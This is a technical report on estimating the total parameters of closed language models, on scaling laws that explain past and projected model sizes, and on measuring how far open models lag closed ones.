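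The method tracks total parameters, which is an advantage over estimating size from price or speed. Among the mixture-of-experts models in the revised paper, total parameters account for 67 per cent of the variation in accuracy, compared with 41 per cent for active parameters. The method relies on newer models storing no more facts per parameter than older ones. Li's data on open models support this assumption.

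### Lower bounds from memorised texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size by giving it a few words from a famous text, such as *Hamlet* or the United States Constitution, and asking for the next word. The test doesn't rely on obscure facts or on judgments about answers. Nearly every developer's training data contains these texts many times, so differences in recall should mostly reflect how much a model can store.

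The test measures how often a model can supply the next word after a passage from one of 37 famous texts. The passages come in six lengths, from 4 to 24 words. For each text and length, the test samples 100 random places and tries five different prompts at each, counting the answer as correct if any of the five succeeds. Four obscure recent works provide a baseline for how well the model predicts text it has hardly seen. This gives 444 accuracy figures per model, half of them raw and half with the baseline subtracted.

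Two calculations turn these figures into a lower bound on size:

- A statistical procedure called principal component analysis reduces the 444 figures to the single score, z, that best separates the models. Nikolić fitted a curve to 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, which gave size = 41.2 × e^(0.617z), in billions. When each model was left out in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the truth, so half the predicted size serves as the lower bound.
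- A second test compares the model with each dense open model, text by text. If the two were equally good, each would win on about half the texts. If the model's advantage is too consistent to be chance, it counts as larger, and the size of the largest open model it beats becomes the bound. Among the dense models themselves, about nine in ten of these verdicts were correct.

The higher of the two results is the final bound. Nikolić tried the method on 16 open mixture-of-experts models, and no bound exceeded the true size, though 16 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The fitted curve gave 302 billion parameters for WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion, so the bound held only because Nikolić halves the curve's result.

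The bounds are also loose, ranging from 11 to 86 per cent of the true size. For the closed models, they came out as follows:

| Closed model | Lower bound on total parameters |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.3 (chat version) | 217 billion |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 | 111 billion |
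| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 104 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 billion |

The repeated figures of 405 and 111 billion are sizes of open models in the comparison set. The largest dense model in the set has 405 billion parameters, so the pairwise test can't produce a higher bound, however large the closed model is.

Four open models in Nikolić's paper have a bound of 111 billion parameters, but their actual sizes range from 397 billion to a trillion. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have the same bound, so GPT-5.4 could be more than twice as large as GPT-4.1. Nikolić takes their equal bounds as a sign that OpenAI stopped adding parameters and improved its models in other ways, but the open models don't support so strong a conclusion.

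The bounds are most useful for catching errors in other estimates. The revised probe formula implies that Claude Sonnet 4 has 49 billion parameters, but Nikolić finds that it has at least 405 billion, which confirms that its refusals distort the probe result. The methods also conflict on Claude's smaller models. Between Claude 3.5 Haiku and the later Haiku 4.5, the April probe estimate falls from 158 billion to 65 billion, while the memorisation bound rises from 35 billion to 49 billion.

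This method only works on models that can answer without reasoning first, which excludes Google's Gemini Pro models and OpenAI's o-series. It would also underestimate the size of a model whose developer trained it not to recite books, for example to avoid copyright disputes.

### Claims, leaks and press reports

Estimates can also draw on statements by people who may know the model's size. The most reliable is a precise statement from the developer, which knows the exact number, though outsiders cannot check it against the model's files as they can for an open model. A vaguer phrase such as "trillion-scale" can describe sizes that differ by a factor of two or more, and may not make clear whether it means total or active parameters.

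A leak that describes the architecture ranks next. If it lists the layers, the experts and their dimensions, anyone can calculate whether they add up to the claimed total, as they can with Kimi K3's published figures. A leak that contains only one round number can't be tested. Even consistent details don't prove that a leak is genuine.

A rival's statement about another company's model is weaker evidence. In April 2026, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, commented on the sizes of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. He may have heard accurate figures from engineers who changed employers, but he may also have been repeating an outside estimate, and he has a commercial interest in how his competitors' models compare with his own. A figure with no stated basis belongs in the notes of a size record rather than in the size column.

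A press report is only as reliable as its original source, so ten articles that repeat one leak count as one piece of evidence. Repetition can still make a figure standard. Erdil, for example, uses the 1.8 trillion parameters reported for GPT-4 as the reference point for estimates of later models but gives no source for the figure. If it's wrong, the claim that GPT-4o is an eighth of GPT-4's size is wrong too. The estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o would be less affected, because the speed and cost of serving a model depend on its actual number of parameters.

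Measurements can only weakly check claims about a model's size. The April probes give an estimate of 666 billion parameters for GPT-4, with an interval from 223 billion to 2.0 trillion that just includes the reported 1.8 trillion. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Max they give 685 billion, and Epoch AI's rough figure of a trillion is well inside that estimate's interval.

### Stating the size as a range

The table compares the estimates of total parameters, in billions, for six closed models. The outside recheck is the one that removed the floor and the flagged questions. The last column gives lower bounds rather than estimates.

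| Model | Price and speed | Probes, April | Probes, outside recheck | Probes, July | Memorised texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 200 | 720 | – | – | at least 111 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 2,200 | – | 2,200 | at least 111 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 1,730 | 661 | – | at least 405 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 5,300 | 1,399 | – | at least 433 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 4,000 | 1,132 | 538 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 9,700 | 1,458 | 4,700 | – |

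GPT-4o is the only one of these models with results from all three methods, and the results conflict. Its price and speed suggest that it is far smaller than GPT-4, but the April probes put it slightly larger, at 720 billion parameters compared with 666 billion. Both could be partly right if GPT-4o has many parameters but uses few of them per token, which would make it knowledgeable as well as fast and cheap. Errors in the probes could equally explain the difference.

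A usable estimate needs two ranges and should specify that both refer to total parameters. The inner range runs from the lowest to the highest central estimate among methods without a known fault. The outer range runs from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit of those methods' 90 per cent intervals. If a memorisation bound is higher than the bottom of the outer range, it replaces that figure.

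The estimate for GPT-5.5 excludes the April figure because Li has since replaced the scoring behind it. The outside recheck gives 1.5 trillion parameters and the July version gives 4.7 trillion, with intervals that together run from 0.26 to 15 trillion. GPT-5.5 therefore probably has between 1.5 and 5 trillion total parameters, though anything from 0.3 to 15 trillion is possible. For Claude Opus 4.6, the recheck gives 1.4 trillion, with an interval from 0.25 to 8 trillion. The memorisation bound raises the lower limit to 0.43 trillion.

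The two intervals for GPT-5.5 overlap from 1.5 to 8.3 trillion parameters, but narrowing the range to that overlap would be justified only if the estimates were independent. Both come from largely the same questions, so if GPT-5.5's training data covered those subjects unusually well, both are too high. Averaging them would not remove the shared error. Agreement between an estimate based on price and one based on recall would be stronger evidence, because a developer's profit margin doesn't affect how many facts its model can recall.

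Such entries belong under "Speculative" in the size record. They can't show whether the largest closed models are bigger than the largest open one, Kimi K3, because its 2.8 trillion parameters fall inside the ranges for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6. Adding K3 to Li's calibration could help to narrow those ranges. The largest model in the calibration has 1.6 trillion parameters, and K3 would extend the known sizes to the middle of GPT-5.5's probable range.

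## How to explain past changes in model size and project the next ones

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. In 2022, researchers sharply revised their estimate of which balance gives the lowest error, which led developers to build smaller models. The cost of serving millions of users also pushed sizes down. Cheaper memory and sparser mixture-of-experts designs are now pushing sizes up again.

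### The best size for a training budget

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best model size grows with training compute raised to the power 0.73, and the best amount of text with compute raised to the power 0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times as much compute should build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, fits this advice. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

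Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at Google's DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training more than 400 models. In one of their three methods, they trained models of several sizes with the same amount of compute each, noted which size had the lowest error, and repeated this for nine amounts of compute. They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, each with roughly the square root of compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent and Gopher 60 per cent.

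Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan's team had gone wrong by using one schedule of training steps for runs of every length, which misjudged the shorter runs. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* puts much of the difference down to the missing embedding tables, which make up a large share of a very small model. Either way, developers adopted the Chinchilla result, usually as a rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Putting that into the compute rule gives

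training compute = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N = √(compute ÷ 120)

where N is the number of parameters. A budget of 2e25 FLOP, about what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, gives 0.41 trillion parameters and 8.2 trillion tokens. A budget of 5e26 gives 2.0 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens, so 25 times the compute pays for only five times the size. GPT-3's own budget would have been better spent on a model of about 51 billion parameters, less than a third of its actual size.

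The new rule also made large models much more expensive to train. In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) estimated that a trillion-parameter model would have cost about $25 million under the older trend and about $650 million under Chinchilla's, though the second model would be far more capable.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is an average from one set of experiments, and the best ratio varies with the training text. In its own tests for Llama 3.1, Meta found that the best model for 3.8e25 FLOP would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. A ratio of 20 would have given 563 billion parameters. Doubling the ratio lowers the best size by 29 per cent, so a size derived this way is accurate to within a factor of about 1.5.

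### What changes for mixture-of-experts models

The derivation above assumes a dense model. In a mixture of experts, compute depends on the active parameters, while the inactive experts still add to what the model can learn. The three large open models with published token counts were all trained on far more than 20 tokens per active parameter.

| Model | Total ÷ active parameters | Training tokens per active parameter | Training tokens per total parameter |
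|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | 31 | 484 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 33 | 673 | 21 |

The last column stays close to 20. Nothing in the Chinchilla experiments predicts this, and with three models it may be a coincidence, but it gives a usable rule of thumb. If s is the ratio of total to active parameters, then

total parameters ≈ √(s × compute ÷ 120)

which is the dense optimum multiplied by √s. With s = 25, a budget of 2e25 FLOP gives 2 trillion total parameters instead of 0.4 trillion, and 5e26 gives 10 trillion instead of 2 trillion. Ignoring this factor leads to large errors. Lohn worked out from GPT-4's reported cost of $100 million that it should have 369 to 520 billion parameters, but also noted rumours of a mixture of experts, and the total later reported was 1.8 trillion.

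Mistral Large 4 was not used to set the rule, so it provides a rough test of it. Mistral trained the model for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors, and it uses 49 billion of its trillion parameters per token, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Each processor can do about 2.5e15 operations a second. If they ran at 35 per cent of that, a common rate, the run used about 1.8e25 FLOP. The rule then predicts 1.75 trillion total parameters, almost twice the actual trillion. Either Mistral used more text per parameter than the Chinese developers did, or its processors ran at less than 35 per cent of their capacity.

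The rule also works only if there is enough text. The 10-trillion-parameter model would need about 200 trillion tokens, six times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. A developer that can't find that much has to repeat text, generate it, or use the compute for more active parameters or reinforcement learning.

### Why developers built smaller models after GPT-4

Chinchilla's rule minimises the cost of training, but a popular model may process more tokens for its users than it did in training. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore added the cost of use:

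total compute = 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens processed for users

Inference takes two operations per parameter for each token because it has no backward pass. Inference compute therefore also grows with model size, so a developer that expects heavy use should train a smaller model on more data. Sardana and colleagues estimate that this starts to matter at around a billion requests. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

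How much smaller the model can get follows from an equation for the error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted Hoffmann's data after finding faults in the original fit, and got

error = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

where D is the number of training tokens. The first number is the error that would remain with unlimited size and text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as it reads more. The table uses this equation to find smaller models with the same error as Chinchilla.

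| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Training compute | Compute per token served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 5.2 | 0.25 |

Halving the model takes 30 per cent more training compute, which lower inference compute offsets after about 2.5 trillion tokens served. Halving it again is a much worse trade-off. A model below about 11 billion parameters can't reach the same error with any amount of training text, because the part of the error that depends on model size is too large. Overtraining can therefore shrink models only once, by a factor of roughly two to four.

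Erdil puts this kind of demand first among the causes of the shrinkage, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 suddenly brought developers far more users than they had planned for. Meta is the clearest example, since its model sizes are public. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both came in a 70-billion-parameter version, but Meta trained the first on 2 trillion tokens and the second on 15 trillion, so training compute rose more than sevenfold while size stayed the same. Users of open models also preferred smaller ones. Lohn found that they downloaded the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA 25 times as often as the 65-billion-parameter version.

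Distillation made small models better still. In its simplest form, a developer has a large model write text and trains a small one on it. Erdil thinks it likely that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were made this way. Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA on a few hundred dollars' worth of ChatGPT's output and reported that human judges found the two comparable. Lohn recounts that others then showed the small model had picked up ChatGPT's style more than its knowledge, and that later work recovered part of the difference. Someone must still train the large model first, so distillation can shrink the models a company sells without shrinking its largest model.

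Erdil also cites long reasoning as a reason for smaller models. A model that only chats needs to write just a little faster than a human reads. A reasoning model may write ten hidden tokens for each one it shows, which makes fast, cheap tokens more valuable and favours a small model. The effect reverses at large inference budgets, because Erdil expects a small model to become less coherent over long texts and to miss complicated patterns. If two models have the same large budget, the larger one should therefore perform better.

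Developers also began to generate training text with other models. That takes compute which the compute rule doesn't count, and leaves less for parameters.

Erdil also lists the move from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's as a cause. That move ended the training of very large models on as little text as GPT-3 and Gopher used, but how much it contributed to the change in size from GPT-4 to GPT-4o is harder to judge. Hoffmann and colleagues published the Chinchilla rule in March 2022, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by that August. OpenAI may therefore have settled the design before it knew the result, or it may have found the same thing on its own. The size of the change is also uncertain, because the estimates for GPT-4o conflict.

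### Why sizes are rising again

Two changes have made models with many parameters cheaper to serve. One is the spread of sparse mixture-of-experts models, which let developers add parameters without much more computation per token. The ratio of total to active parameters can't keep rising at the same pace forever, and recently it hasn't. It rose from 18 in DeepSeek-V3 to 33 in V4-Pro, but it is 27 in Kimi K3 and 20 in both Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo.

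The other change is in memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, the standard machine of 2023, has 640 gigabytes, too little for a trillion parameters even at one byte each. Nvidia now sells racks of 72 GB300 processors with about 20 terabytes in total. At one byte per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model takes up about half of that.

The effect on prices is large. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and ABC Money reports that Amazon serves it at roughly 400 tokens a second for $3 per million output tokens. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-4o, which was slower and, by Erdil's estimate, had only about 200 billion parameters. Amazon may be selling Ergo at a low margin to promote its own chips, but even at three times the price, Ergo would cost slightly less than GPT-4o did, despite being several times larger.

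### The Densing Law and the recall of facts

If models of a fixed size keep improving, developers might not need bigger ones. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures that improvement as density. A model's density is the estimated number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to match its benchmark scores, divided by the number of parameters it actually has. A 10-billion-parameter model that performs like a 20-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The best density among open models doubled every three to four months.

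At a doubling time of 3.5 months, density rises 116-fold in two years. Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, but that is only a tenfold rise in about three years, or a doubling every eleven months. Part of the rise also doesn't come from better use of parameters. The measure ignores how much text a model was trained on, so an overtrained model counts as denser. A model trained on material close to the benchmarks also counts as denser.

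Li tested whether the Densing Law applies to facts, using the same knowledge probes used to estimate the size of closed models. Under the revised scoring, doubling a model's parameters adds about 4.8 percentage points of accuracy. If density for facts doubled every 3.5 months, newer models should beat older ones of the same size by about 1.3 points for each month between them. Across 100 dated open models, Li found a gain of 0.13 points a month, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.04 to 0.33. That is about 3 points over two years, compared with the 31 the Densing Law predicts.

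This rules out the Densing Law for rare facts, but it doesn't show that the number of facts per parameter is constant. At the top of the interval, 0.33 points a month, that number would still double about every fifteen months. Newer open models may also decline to answer more often, in which case their measured recall would understate what they have stored.

Both findings can be true because procedures and facts take up space differently. A method for solving equations is one procedure that covers endless cases, and better training can find a more compact version of it. A museum's founding year can't be worked out from other facts, so the model has to store it in full however good the training is. Li treats a model's parameters as divided between facts, procedures and command of language. If procedures and language take up less space, more is left for facts, which would produce a slow rise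 like the one Li measured.

A developer that wants a programming assistant can therefore use the gains in density to make the model smaller and let it look up facts, but a model that stores wide knowledge itself still needs more parameters. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that storing all the facts in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes over the data. Rising density has also not stopped models from growing so far. The total size of the largest open models grew more than twofold a year while density rose, and developers used much of the gain in density to make models more capable.

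### Grading Erdil's forecasts

In December 2024 Erdil argued that models would stop shrinking, because the main causes of the shrinkage could each happen only once, while hardware would keep improving. He expected next-generation models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 in the first half of 2025, and gave an 80 per cent probability that most of them would have more parameters than GPT-4.

Erdil's forecast can't be checked for certain, because the threshold of 1.8 trillion parameters is a press figure and OpenAI and Anthropic published no sizes. The available estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. The revised knowledge probes put GPT-4.1, from April 2025, at 2.2 trillion parameters without a penalty for wrong answers and at 1.3 trillion with a heavy one. Elon Musk said in November 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 had 3 trillion, which would count in Erdil's favour. The forecast clearly failed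 for open models. The largest of that generation, Kimi K2, has a trillion parameters, and no open model in the size record passed 1.8 trillion until Kimi K3 in July 2026. Erdil was right about the direction, but on the disclosed sizes alone he was about a year early.

Erdil's second forecast gave a 60 per cent chance that frontier sizes would grow less than tenfold in the three years after those models came out. That period ends around the middle of 2028 and is roughly half over. Tenfold growth in three years requires 2.15-fold growth a year. The largest open models grew 2.3-fold a year up to Kimi K3, which would mean twelvefold growth over three years. Including Mistral Large 4 and Ergo lowers the rate to 1.6-fold a year, or fourfold over three years. Measured from Kimi K2, the forecast fails if an open model reaches 10 trillion parameters before the period ends. For closed models, the limit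 is about 18 trillion if the starting point is near GPT-4's size, well above anything announced. The 60 per cent estimate still looks about right for open models and somewhat low for closed ones.

He also guessed that customers would prefer models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reason at length over a 100-trillion-parameter model. He estimated that 2024 hardware could serve the larger model at 10 to 20 tokens a second for $3,000 per million output tokens, which approaches the cost of hiring a person. All the runs announced since then fall within the range of 1 to 10 trillion parameters.

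### Announced training runs and their status

xAI is the only leading closed developer whose head regularly gives parameter counts. They are Musk's statements, and outsiders have not checked them.

| Model | Stated total parameters | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| xAI v8-small | 0.5 trillion | in service before Grok 4.5 |
| xAI V9-Medium (Grok 4.5 and 4.6) | 1.5 trillion | released in July and August 2026 |
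| Grok 4.7 | 2.1 trillion | missed its date of 12 September 2026 |
| Grok 4.8 | 2.5 trillion | pretrained, unreleased on 10 November 2026 |
| Larger xAI models | 6 and 10 trillion | in training, according to Musk |
| ByteDance model | up to 10 trillion | in pretraining in August 2026 |

The first two rows come from NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026). The step from 0.5 to 1.5 trillion compares a model named "small" with one named "medium", so it isn't a like-for-like tripling within a few months. If Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters, as Musk said, xAI's models had shrunk before this increase.

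The version name given to a model of a particular size can change before release. In July Musk said that a 2-trillion-parameter model called Grok 4.6 would finish its initial training within a week, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026). But the Grok 4.6 released in August still used the 1.5-trillion-parameter base, and the larger model became Grok 4.7, according to iProfesional's *Elon Musk anticipa que Grok 4.7 llegará en 10 días*. In July Musk also thought the larger model would run almost as fast as the smaller one, but by late August he conceded that it would be slower, though he said it would need fewer tokens. A size record should therefore list such models by their base and stated size, and treat the version number as provisional.

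Schedules also slip. Grok 4.7 was late, possibly because xAI had penalised long answers too heavily in reinforcement learning, so the model stopped early on hard tasks. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) gives this explanation and reports Musk's promise that Grok 4.8 would finish its main training in the week of 14 September. Eight weeks later, it was still in reinforcement learning. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that Musk planned to release it to some users that week, called it "not yet incredible", and expected Grok 5 in two or three months. He had earlier said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters and come out in early 2026.

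A shortage of processors doesn't explain the delays. xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had 550,000 GB200 and GB300 processors in September, and Musk planned to bring the number of GB300s alone to 1.1 million by the end of the year, according to IT之家's *马斯克秀 AI 算力* (2026). A fifth of the September processors, running for two months at the rate assumed for Mistral, would supply 5e26 FLOP, enough to train a dense model of 2 trillion parameters or, by the rule of thumb, a mixture of experts with 10 trillion. Serving is the tighter limit. Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026) reports that on 1 November xAI had just cut the usage limits of its Grok Bot agent because, Musk explained, serving it cost too much relative to revenue.

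The ByteDance figure comes from unnamed sources. Free Press Journal's *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model* relays a *Financial Times* report that ByteDance was pretraining a model with up to 10 trillion parameters and had not fixed the final number. The newspaper could not independently verify the report. Pretraining usually takes three to six months, so this run should end between November 2026 and February 2027, with a release some months later at the earliest. The same article gives industry estimates of 8 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 5 trillion for Fable 5, and says several Chinese developers are working on models of around 5 trillion. Anthropic has confirmed neither estimate, and the article doesn't explain the basis for them.

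### A two-year projection

The steps below project the total parameters of the largest open model at the end of 2028. They start from Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion in July 2026, almost two and a half years earlier.

1. Extend the trend in the record at both a fast and a slow rate. Growth of 2.3-fold a year gives 21 trillion parameters, and 1.6-fold gives about 9 trillion.
2. Work out what training compute allows. Epoch AI has found that the compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. Size grows with the square root of compute if sparsity and tokens per parameter stay the same, so by about 2.1-fold a year, which gives 17 trillion. The amount of text would have to grow just as fast, so this is closer to a ceiling than a central estimate.
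3. Check what the developer could afford to serve. One rack of 72 GB300 processors holds perhaps 15 trillion parameters at one byte each, once the users' own data has its share of the memory. Larger models need several racks, newer chips or fewer bits per parameter.
4. List the announced runs, and discount them. Musk's record suggests adding at least six months to a promised date. A run described as "up to" some size may end smaller, and its developer may keep the result closed or release only a distilled version.
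5. Choose a central figure and a range. The trend and compute point to between 9 and 21 trillion parameters, but no open model has passed Kimi K3 in the five months since its release, and the next Chinese models are said to have around 5 trillion. A reasonable projection is 9 trillion, with an 80 per cent range from 4 to 20 trillion.

A common mistake is to start from a record-setting model and apply the growth rate of record-setters without allowing for a pause. Others are mixing total and active parameters and counting an announced model as a released one. Projections for closed models are also harder to check, because the actual size may never be public. The forecaster has to specify in advance what evidence will settle the projection, such as a statement by the developer, and should give a range several times wider than for an open model.

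The projection can be tested at the end of 2027, when the largest open model should have between 5 and 9 trillion parameters at the two growth rates. The projection is too high if no open model has passed 4 trillion by then, and too low if one has passed 12 trillion. The reasoning could be wrong even if the number is right. If new models are trained on far more or far fewer than 20 tokens per total parameter, the rule of thumb used for compute would no longer hold. If later probes found that newer models store clearly more rare facts per parameter, one of the main reasons to expect larger models would disappear. And if ByteDance or xAI completed a 10-trillion-parameter model but sold only smaller ones distilled from it, the largest trained model and the largest available one would need separate projections.

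## How to measure the lag between open and closed models

In measurements published in 2026, the best open models trail closed ones by anywhere from two to six months. The measurements cover largely the same models, so most of the disagreement comes from method. Measuring the lag requires choosing a capability index, deciding which release date to use and what counts as a match, and either measuring on a single day or averaging over many.

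### Choosing a capability index

Measuring the lag means comparing models released months or years apart, so the index has to score old and new models on one scale. Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests in its Intelligence Index, which makes the index poorly suited to this. In mid-July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 57, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. In September, after the index changed version, K3 scored 44, nine points behind the newer Claude Fable 5.1. K3 had not changed, so its 13-point fall came from the new tests.

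The ECI, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, suits the purpose better. So does a second index from Artificial Analysis, the Progress Index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate, and the ECI's equation belongs to the same statistical family.

The choice of index can change a single model's lag almost threefold. DeepSeek-V3 scored 132.3 on the October 2025 edition of the ECI. The first closed models to pass that level, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out 105 days before V3, which makes the lag three and a half months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) applied the same rule to version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index and found a lag of 9.8 months, with V3 level with Claude 3 Opus. That version uses tests hard enough for the models of 2026, so older models all score low, and yaroslavvb warns that their order is noisy.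 The ECI also includes older and easier tests, so it is probably the better guide to 2024.

Even the ECI's scale shifts between editions. OpenAI's o3 was about 6 points below GPT-5 in the October 2025 edition and less than 3 points below it in the May 2026 edition. A gap between open and closed models of 7 points in one edition and 8 in the other therefore doesn't show that the gap has grown. To compare the gap at two dates, the scores for both dates have to come from the same edition.

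### Deciding what counts as catching up

The gap is easier to measure than the lag because it takes only a subtraction. It is the right figure for choosing between two models today, but forecasting when other developers will have a capability requires the lag.

One way to measure the lag is to take an open model's score and look back to the day a closed model first reached it. Another is to pick a closed model and measure the time until an open model equals it. Looking back usually gives a shorter lag, because closed models improve in jumps and an open model's score often falls between the scores before and after a jump.

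*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the release of each open model, and finds, for example, that DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. OpenAI had released o1-preview exactly 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts forward from the release of o1-preview until an open model equals it. R1 scored 12 points lower than o1-preview on SemiAnalysis's tests, and closed the gap only with its May 2025 update, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out.

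Looking back is also sensitive to tiny differences in score. GLM-5.1, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 149.94 on the ECI in April 2026, just under GPT-5's 150.00. GPT-5 was the first closed model to pass 149.94, so GLM-5.1 was 243 days behind on its release day. If it had scored 150.01, the first closed model above it would have been Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, and the lag would have been 140 days. An extra 0.07 points would have cut the lag by more than three months, even though the 90 per cent interval for GLM-5.1's score is almost 10 points wide. A measurement therefore needs either a rule for near-ties or an average over many models or days.

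The choice of release date matters less, but it can still shift the result by weeks. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, but would have been 84 days behind at its service launch eleven days earlier. Sometimes a developer holds the weights back, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 because of its cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The right date is the service launch if the question is when an open developer had built the capability, and the weights release if the question is when nobody could control it any longer, since a developer can still switch off a service.

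Closed models also exist before customers can use them. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. A lag based on public releases measures how far open models trail the closed models on sale, so it understates how far they trail the ones developers have internally.

### Epoch's procedure of May 2026

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the lag for Epoch AI over the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They handle near-ties with a statistical test and average over days:

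1. For each day, find the open model with the highest ECI score among those already available.
2. Estimate how uncertain the scores are with a bootstrap. This means drawing a new set of benchmark results at random from the existing ones, so that some results appear several times and others not at all, and refitting the whole index to the new set. After many such draws, every model has a spread of possible scores.
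3. In each draw, compare the open model with every model that once led the index. Both scores come from the same draw, so a draw that raises all scores alike doesn't distort the comparison.
4. Count the open model as having caught up with a former leader if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the draws.
5. Find the latest date on which the leading model was one that the open model has caught up with. The time since then is the lag for that day.
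6. Average the lags over all days in the period.

The 5 per cent rule can shorten the measured lag, as the scores Epoch AI published with the analysis show. On 1 March 2026, Kimi K2.5 had a score of 148.2. Closed models had passed that score with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so on a strict comparison K2.5 was 206 days behind. But GPT-5 is less than 2 points above K2.5 and both scores are uncertain by several points, so K2.5 probably beats it in more than 5 per cent of the draws. If K2.5 counts as level with GPT-5 but not with Gemini 3 Pro, which took the lead on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.5, the lag falls to 103 days.

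Over the whole period, the average lag was four months. It rises to six months if the open model's score has to be strictly higher than the closed model's. The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. This gap is easy to check because it doesn't depend on the 5 per cent rule, and recalculating it for the same days from published scores and release dates gives an average of 8.1 points. The gap was smallest, at 6 points, just after K2.5 came out, and largest, at 9.5 points, in March, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro and before any open model had followed.

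The 5 per cent rule favours open models because it counts a statistically uncertain difference as a tie. A model that scores below a former leader in 94 of 100 draws still counts as level with it. The rule also gives a shorter lag when there has been less testing, because fewer benchmark results make the scores less certain and more comparisons end as ties. The strict figure of six months doesn't have this bias, but a trivial difference in score can change it by months, as with GLM-5.1, so it is better to quote Epoch's result with both the strict figure and the one based on the 5 per cent rule.

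Edwards and Emberson give two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which needs a separate correction, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. However, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which Epoch's table dates to 24 April 2026, had not been run on enough tests to get a score. If it was better than the best open model with a score, the true lag for the last five weeks is shorter than Epoch's estimate.

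### Converting points into months

Many sources give only a gap in points. The conversion is

lag in months ≈ 12 × gap ÷ points the frontier gains per year

The frontier score on the ECI has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year, so a gap of 8 points equals a lag of 6.4 to 6.9 months. That is close to Epoch's strict figure of six months and well above its main figure of four.

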